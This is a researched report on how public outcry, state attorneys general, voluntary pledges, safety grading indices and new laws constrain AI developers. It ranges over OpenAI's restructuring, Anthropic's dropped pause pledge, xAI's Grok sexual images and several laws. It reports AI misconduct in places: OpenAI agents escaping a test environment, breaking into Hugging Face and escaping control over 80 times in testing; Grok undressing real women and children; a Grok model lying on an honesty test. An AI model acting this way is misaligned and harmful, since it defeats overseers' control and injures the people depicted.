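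The campaign may still have mattered. Bonta and Jennings are elected, and a public letter with famous signatories made it more awkward for them to approve the plan quietly. The campaigners also gave them a legal case and a list of safeguards to defend. The list included a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. The final agreement brought the charter back, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". The reputational pressure may have worked mainly on the officials, who then applied legal pressure to the company, but there is no public record of their deliberations to confirm this.

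Musk had given OpenAI another reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. On 10 February 2025 he and a group of investors offered to buy the nonprofit's assets, according to The Mendocino Voice. A week later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to help fend off a hostile takeover. The nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors is also a good defence against a takeover, whatever the nonprofit does about safety. But OpenAI did not need to give a committee the power to stop a product, or to meet state officials every quarter, to defend itself against Musk. Those terms are better evidence of what the attorneys general achieved than the power to appoint directors is.

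Musk's lawsuit cannot settle the question of cause. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, as Fortune (2026) points out, although the verdict is sometimes described as a vindication of the restructuring.

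### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general agreed at the end of October 2025 not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI completed it on 28 October. In return they obtained about 20 commitments. The main ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
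- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The state can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense.
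- Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission every year.

OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum without the state's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Google's 2018 weapons pledge included neither provision.

The table compares the result with what came before. It draws on the campaigners' assessment in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

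| Safeguard | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Yes, including management | No | Appoints directors; veto on safety and security |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
| Charter's promise to stop competing | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as part of the charter |
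| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19%, no profits above the cap | 26%, plus a right to more shares, no profits above the cap |

The campaigners recovered more on oversight than on the terms that stood to benefit investors most. If AGI proves as profitable as OpenAI has predicted, the profits above the old cap and the right to govern the technology could be worth far more than anything else in the table. The nonprofit's larger stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, offsets part of that loss. The nonprofit also has a right to additional shares, but only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this condition gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when it should be judging safety.

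### How much control the nonprofit has

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, thinks the concession is largely symbolic. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman was arguably such an attempt, but he was reinstated within a week, so it is weak evidence against Weissman's claim.

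The campaigners are less dismissive, calling the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but a clear step down from the old structure. One of their main worries is that nearly the same people sit on the nonprofit's board and the company's. At the start, Kolter was the only director who served on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, with a second such director due within a year. Directors who approved a product launch for the company are unlikely to dismiss themselves over it when acting for the nonprofit. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

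The safety committee has broad formal powers, but an unpublished document from September 2024 defines some of them. The committee's members work part-time and oversee a company with thousands of employees. The charter's promise to stop competing may not be legally binding, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

According to ABC7 News, an expert witness for the defence examined other nonprofits with for-profit subsidiaries and found that most had less control over them than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own. That is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI's structure is a sham by ordinary standards. But OpenAI promised more than the ordinary standard and warned that its technology could do severe harm, so the comparison is less reassuring in its case.

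The veto substantively changes OpenAI's legal structure, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it has changed the company's conduct. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security breaches, so they don't show whether the committee would overrule executives before anything had gone wrong. If the committee did overrule them, it would face some of the same pressure as the directors in 2023, from investors, staff who own shares, and customers waiting for the product.

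The state attorneys general had advantages that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. They can take trustees to court for neglecting the mission, and they do not depend on OpenAI's employees or Microsoft's computers. Staff could avoid the decision that the board tried to impose in 2023 if they changed employers, but doing so would not have secured the agreement OpenAI needed from the states in 2025. The officials could also wait for months while investors grew impatient.

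Even so, the states have their own reasons to accommodate OpenAI. The California memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and its first commitment is to keep the headquarters in the state. It is unclear how much those interests would influence an attorney general deciding whether to defend a committee that had stopped a valuable release.

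## Safety promises, outside grading and the laws that followed

OpenAI needs California's consent to leave its 2025 agreement with the state. Developers can back out of most of their other safety promises much more easily, because these are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges a company to keep. Many appear in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards a model would need if it had certain abilities. Developers write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have graded how well companies keep such promises, and legislators have turned some of them into legal duties.

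### How a promise could hold a company to its word

Once a company has promised to run a safety test, its critics only have to show that it skipped the test, and no longer have to persuade people that skipping it is wrong.

The invented developer from the first section illustrates the difference. When it had a rival, it skipped the tests because waiting would cost $450 million and the expected loss from skipping them was only $300 million (a 20% chance of losing $1.5 billion). Suppose it had publicly promised to run them, and breaking the promise would anger customers and staff enough to raise the possible loss to $2.5 billion. The expected loss would then be $500 million, so the company would wait.

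But the company could also withdraw the promise openly, saying that circumstances have changed. If withdrawing it costs $100 million in goodwill, the company's total expected loss is $400 million, including the original $300 million from skipping the tests. That is less than the $450 million cost of waiting, so the company withdraws the promise and skips the tests. A promise therefore restrains a company only if outsiders can tell when the company breaks it and withdrawing it openly would also be expensive.

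### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

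In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Those 11 may still have protected their weights, because companies earned points only for published evidence and have good reason to keep their defences secret. Some signatories do little model development, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

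Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed what a company did, because Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, after they had signed, and had no non-signatories for comparison. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, so it would probably have earned some of its points without the commitments. Companies that signed early scored higher, but they may have signed early because they were already doing much of what the White House asked. Research on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same difficulty.

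The wording of the July 2023 commitments made the effect even harder to detect. They covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could keep them for a while without changing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly after six months what they have done about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

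Repeated scoring can at least show whether companies are changing. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of an index that measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The stated aim of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was to encourage disclosure as well as measure it. It used 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use the models.

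| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Questions | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports for the index | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | The companies for seven, the researchers for six | Revised | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is fairly good evidence that grading can produce disclosure. The questions had not changed, and every company in both editions published something new. On average, companies' reports for the index included previously unpublished information on 16.6 questions. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they used to train their main models. Other disclosures were easy to make, such as saying that the company did not use human workers to create training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency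 Index* (2024) claims only that the index drives improvement "in tandem with other interventions".

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the questions, the companies and the way of collecting information all changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral, a French developer, lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost between two and six. New questions could explain some of these losses, but at least some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left them out in 2025.

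Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, had the three highest scores. Business customers may ask for this kind of information before signing a contract, but few home chatbot users would.

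### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, grades companies on safety more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. The table shows the overall grades alongside those from the previous edition.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
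| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

These grades depend more on opinion than the transparency scores do. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies also earn credit on two indicators for cooperating with the institute, by answering its survey and by endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the method did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

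The index has had a modest effect on disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies took part in its survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five companies also responded for the July 2026 edition, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and three of those four received an F. A bad grade puts little pressure on a company if its customers and staff don't care about it.

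Meta improved after publishing a more detailed safety framework, though a legal deadline in Europe or California may have been the reason. A company that knows the indicators in advance can also concentrate on them, as face-analysis companies did after their audits.

### Google's late model card

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document that reports a model's tests, limits and risks. Google had promised the White House public reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had also joined other developers in promising to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

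A Google executive told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental and that the card would come when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller version at the end of the month. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the first version "meager". That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

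The model did not become generally available until June, so Google published the card about two months earlier than the executive had indicated. Criticism probably led Google to publish it sooner, although Google had also widened access to the model in April. Publishing the card required little of the company, because it had already run tests and could keep the model available while writing them up.

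Google published a model card alongside its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. But a similar dispute followed in February 2026, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

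A spokesperson first told the group that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If she is right, people used the model for a week before its card appeared, so Google was one week late instead of three.

### Precise promises and vague ones

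xAI made an unusually precise promise, so its critics could easily check whether it had kept it. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

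OpenAI's wording was more open to dispute. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to receive a "High" rating for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework appeared to require extra safeguards against such a model disobeying its instructions. In its safety report, OpenAI admitted that its measures might not seem to meet that standard, but called the wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear.

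No outside body could settle either dispute before the models went on sale. xAI's promise included a number, so anyone could verify the accusation against it, while OpenAI could argue over what its promise meant. A company that wants to protect its reputation therefore has a reason to keep its promises vague.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger security and protection against misuse. Anthropic promised that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up.

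Anthropic's 2023 policy had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but not for competition from an ordinary commercial rival. Anthropic would have to consult governments before using the exception. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

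On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published reports about risks and plans for reducing them.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change, according to Futurism: rivals were advancing quickly, and an "anti-regulatory political climate" meant no law would make them take the same precautions. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and denied that the change was a U-turn.

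Futurism called this a spurious justification for abandoning the promise at the centre of Anthropic's public image. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause mattered only because they might carry on. In July 2024, the policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for training runs costing billions of dollars would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Two years later, their prediction looks fairly accurate.

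Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the rewrite. In Gallagher's account, he said that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Testers had a reason not to find a model dangerous if that finding would force a ruinous pause. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he thought it was real. A promise that a company won't keep can also mislead employees who join because of it and legislators who see less need for a law.

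Karnofsky identifies a real problem but doesn't show that dropping the pause was the best solution. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, so that its own staff were not under the same pressure. That would not have addressed competition from rivals, and if Anthropic had paused alone, it might have lost its business without making anyone safer. In September 2026 it did promise to give outside evaluators a place inside the company.

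The rewrite also came on the day Amodei met Hegseth over military use of Claude, so some people suspected that Anthropic was giving in to the Pentagon. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms two days later and lost its government business.

Any financial cost is hard to find. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. The company also gained new users and praise in the same week for refusing the Pentagon's terms, so any customers who left over the pause would be hard to detect in the totals. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, but its reviewers still gave the company the highest grade, the same C+ as before. Some staff may have trusted their employer less, but no published figures show it.

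The same reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Customers and engineers disappointed with Anthropic therefore had few better places to go. The similar retreats suggest that competition mattered more than anything specific to Anthropic.

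### Laws that make publication a duty

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, California already required large developers to publish a safety framework. State senator Scott Wiener had first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after the technology industry objected. Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

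SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the main requirements:

- Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, put it into practice and review it every year.
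- They must publish a report on each new or substantially changed model before deploying it.
- They must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.
- All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify which safeguards a developer must use.

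*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying weakened the bill. Wiener's earlier bill would have required outside audits, but SB 53 does not. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

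The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

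| Law | Duties begin | Maximum penalty | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Certain employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None of its own; general labour law applies |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower rules apply from 2 August 2026 |

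The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter 2026 sales rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. For the hypothetical developer, a $1 million fine would be half a percent of the $200 million it would save by skipping a three-month delay. The European fine, 3 percent of a year's sales, would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at that rate, which could be enough by itself to change a decision.

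SB 53 therefore has to work mainly by making it easier to discover that a company has broken a promise. Whistleblowers could help, but late amendments narrowed their protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else would probably have to rely on other laws. The incident reports go to a state office, not the public, so they add little to reputational pressure unless officials act on them or someone leaks them.

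The state laws may not last either. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### What developers published around the deadlines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, before any of these laws applied to them. Reputational pressure and their own staff's beliefs therefore explain the first frameworks better than legal duty does. xAI, by contrast, promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025 but produced a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. The full version came six months late, in the same month that the European duties began. The law may have prompted it, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

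As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. It also found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who could stop a release. It judged that Mistral, in Europe, still needed to publish a full framework. The institute's evidence ended two months before the European Commission could impose fines, so Mistral's F is a poor guide to how well the law works once companies can be fined.

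Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework the law required. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with risk categories but no binding safeguards for them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could drop the pause commitment two months later without breaching its legal framework.

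This was a sensible way for Anthropic to limit its legal exposure, and one that any company's lawyers might have recommended. It also shows a weakness in a law that makes companies follow rules they write for themselves. The law makes it riskier to break a strict promise, which gives a careful company a reason to put less in the legal document. It also lets a careless company comply with the publication requirement by publishing rules it already follows.

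Gallagher suggests a remedy from financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for officials to write good standards into law. These positions are partly compatible, since technical experts could write and update the standards without working for the companies.

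Some developers have resisted publishing information at all. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to disclose what data they trained on. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company could ignore its score in the transparency index, where it had just tied for last, but it had to go to court to avoid the law's requirement.

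### The first large case

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The likely reason is that most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack fell well short of that.

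In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". Given the timing, the attack and the outcry over it probably caused the reversal. But asking for a stricter law requires little of OpenAI until legislators pass one, and a law that also binds competitors would reduce the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own precautions.

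State officials responded with powers they already had. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the state's agreement with OpenAI a year earlier, announced a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company.

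On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI and its controlling nonprofit. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while failing to follow its own policies. He also alleges that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that it has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

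Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be only $200,000, although it might count misleading statements or affected customers instead. More importantly, Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its testing and give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

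OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had investigated the attack openly and cooperated with Bonta's office, but Bonta accuses it of withholding details of other incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI even though California depends heavily on the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The lawsuit partly resolves the doubt about whether Bonta would confront OpenAI, though he acted only after an attack.

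If he wins on the claim of deception, OpenAI's voluntary assurances will have had legal consequences even though they didn't provide for any. That would make every developer's safety promises legally riskier to break, including promises that SB 53 doesn't cover. It would also give developers another reason to promise less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish something, but it lets them decide how much to promise.

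## Public anger over sexual images, Instagram photos and data centres

Few people read safety frameworks, but most can judge a fake sexual picture of a real woman or a higher electricity bill. In 2026 developers made four decisions after people objected to something they could see or had heard about in advance. Meta withdrew an Instagram feature within days. OpenAI shelved an erotic chatbot before releasing it. It later offered better terms to towns near its data centres but did not agree to build fewer. xAI restricted Grok's sexual images in stages, and users soon found ways round the early restrictions.

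### Grok's images of real people

Grok has its own account on X, the social network that Musk owns, and users can give it instructions in public. In May 2025 reporters noticed that some users were sending it photographs of women and asking it to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results as replies. By the end of December this had become a craze. Reuters counted 102 requests for bikini pictures in ten minutes on 2 January 2026, and a separate analysis estimated that a few days later Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Some of the images showed children.

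Musk and xAI were dismissive at first. On 2 January, the day French ministers reported the images to prosecutors, Musk posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. xAI answered journalists with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies". On 5 January a spokesman for the European Commission said "This is not spicy. This is illegal", according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. X's statement held users responsible, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

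The restrictions then came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | What had just happened | What the company restricted | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Ofcom, the British regulator, had given X until that day to explain itself | Grok's account stopped making images for people who didn't pay | Anyone could still use X's "Edit image" button or Grok's own app and website |
| 14 January | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California had opened investigations | Grok's account stopped editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Reporters found the block easy to get round |
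| 21 January | The Philippines had blocked Grok five days earlier | xAI promised the Philippines that it would remove certain tools | In June, *Wired* reported that Grok still hosted sexual deepfakes of famous women |
| 19 March | Three Tennessee teenagers had sued xAI three days earlier | Grok's app and website limited image-making to paying subscribers | Subscribers could still make images |
| By 14 October | Ofcom had continued to press the company | People in Britain could no longer make or view pornographic images in the Grok app | Ofcom was still monitoring the change |

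The limit in March may have been a commercial decision, since generating images uses a lot of computing power and subscriptions bring in money. The January restrictions have a clearer link to the outcry. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) says the block followed "widespread criticism", and DW reports that X also began restricting some image generation by location. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the editing block was not yet working. Ofcom (2026) called X's announcement "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

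Government pressure seems to have influenced xAI more than embarrassment did. Press coverage in May 2025 did not lead the company to remove the feature, although there was much less of it than the following January. The people requesting the pictures were xAI's users, and the women shown in them had little power over the company. The first restriction gave those users a reason to subscribe.

Musk may also have minded the outcry less than most owners would. French prosecutors suspect that he encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). This is unproven, but a social network can profit from almost any kind of attention, which would make L, the possible loss, smaller.

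A government can impose losses on a company whatever its owner thinks of his critics. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In the worst cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, and all three restored access by 1 February, after the company promised or added safeguards.

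xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, did accept some limits that Ofcom had no clear power to demand. British law has a gap in how it covers chatbots, so Ofcom could not investigate images that people made in the separate Grok app. In its October update, Ofcom reports that the company nevertheless restricted sexualised images of real people there in January. It may have wanted to improve its position in the investigation of X, or to give Parliament less reason to close the gap. The later restrictions on pornography covered only people in Britain. A company worried about its general reputation would have had reason to apply them everywhere, so they look more like an answer to one regulator.

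The restrictions were also incomplete. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters had got sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

Formal enforcement has been much slower than the blocks. Ofcom had not ruled by mid-October. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the existing ones. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires X to assess its risks every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

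### OpenAI's adult mode

In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic conversations for verified adults, on the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults". On 26 March 2026, about ten weeks after xAI's main restriction, OpenAI said it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail.

Most of the known objections came from people close to the company. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Some employees asked how an erotic chatbot fitted a mission to benefit humanity. Investors thought the commercial gain was too small to justify the reputational risk, which amounts to comparing C with p × L.

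The age checks didn't work well enough either. OpenAI's software estimates whether people are over 18 from how they use ChatGPT, and it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week. At that error rate, the software would treat some 12 million minors as adults, though many of them would never look for erotica. Making the software stricter would turn away more adults, who were the intended customers.

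OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. Its executives were cutting what they called peripheral projects to concentrate on productivity tools and a "super app" built around ChatGPT. In the same week, it announced it was winding down Sora, its app for sharing AI videos. Families were also suing the company over harm to teenagers, including suicides, and the US Federal Trade Commission was looking into the effects of chatbots on children.

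These motives are hard to separate, because a side project with a bad reputation is an obvious thing to cut. The advisory board's vote was apparently not enough alone, since OpenAI kept working on the product after it. Investors probably had more influence, because the company depended on them for money. The Grok scandal had just shown what could go wrong, but there is no public evidence that investors had it in mind.

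OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding, so it can still revive the plan. But it held back the product before anyone had been hurt, and the studies of fraud and pollution could not measure that kind of restraint.

### Strangers' photos on Instagram

Meta reversed itself fastest. In July 2026 it launched Muse Image, an image generator with an option that let people name a public Instagram account and use its posts in AI pictures. Meta turned the option on by default, so account holders who objected had to opt out. Users complained, and talent agencies, fearing identity theft, advised their clients to opt out. Social Media Today reports that Meta withdrew the option two days later and conceded that it had "missed the mark".

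The public reaction almost certainly caused the withdrawal, because most regulators can't order anything within two days. The people who objected also mattered to Meta's business. They posted the pictures that bring others to Instagram, and some were celebrities who could have sued. Meta gave up very little, since it removed one way of using Muse Image and kept the model.

The Grok scandal had shown six months earlier what people might do with strangers' photographs, but Meta still turned the feature on by default. A rival's scandal evidently did not stop Meta from launching the feature, though it may have made the company back down sooner.

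### Data centres after the elections

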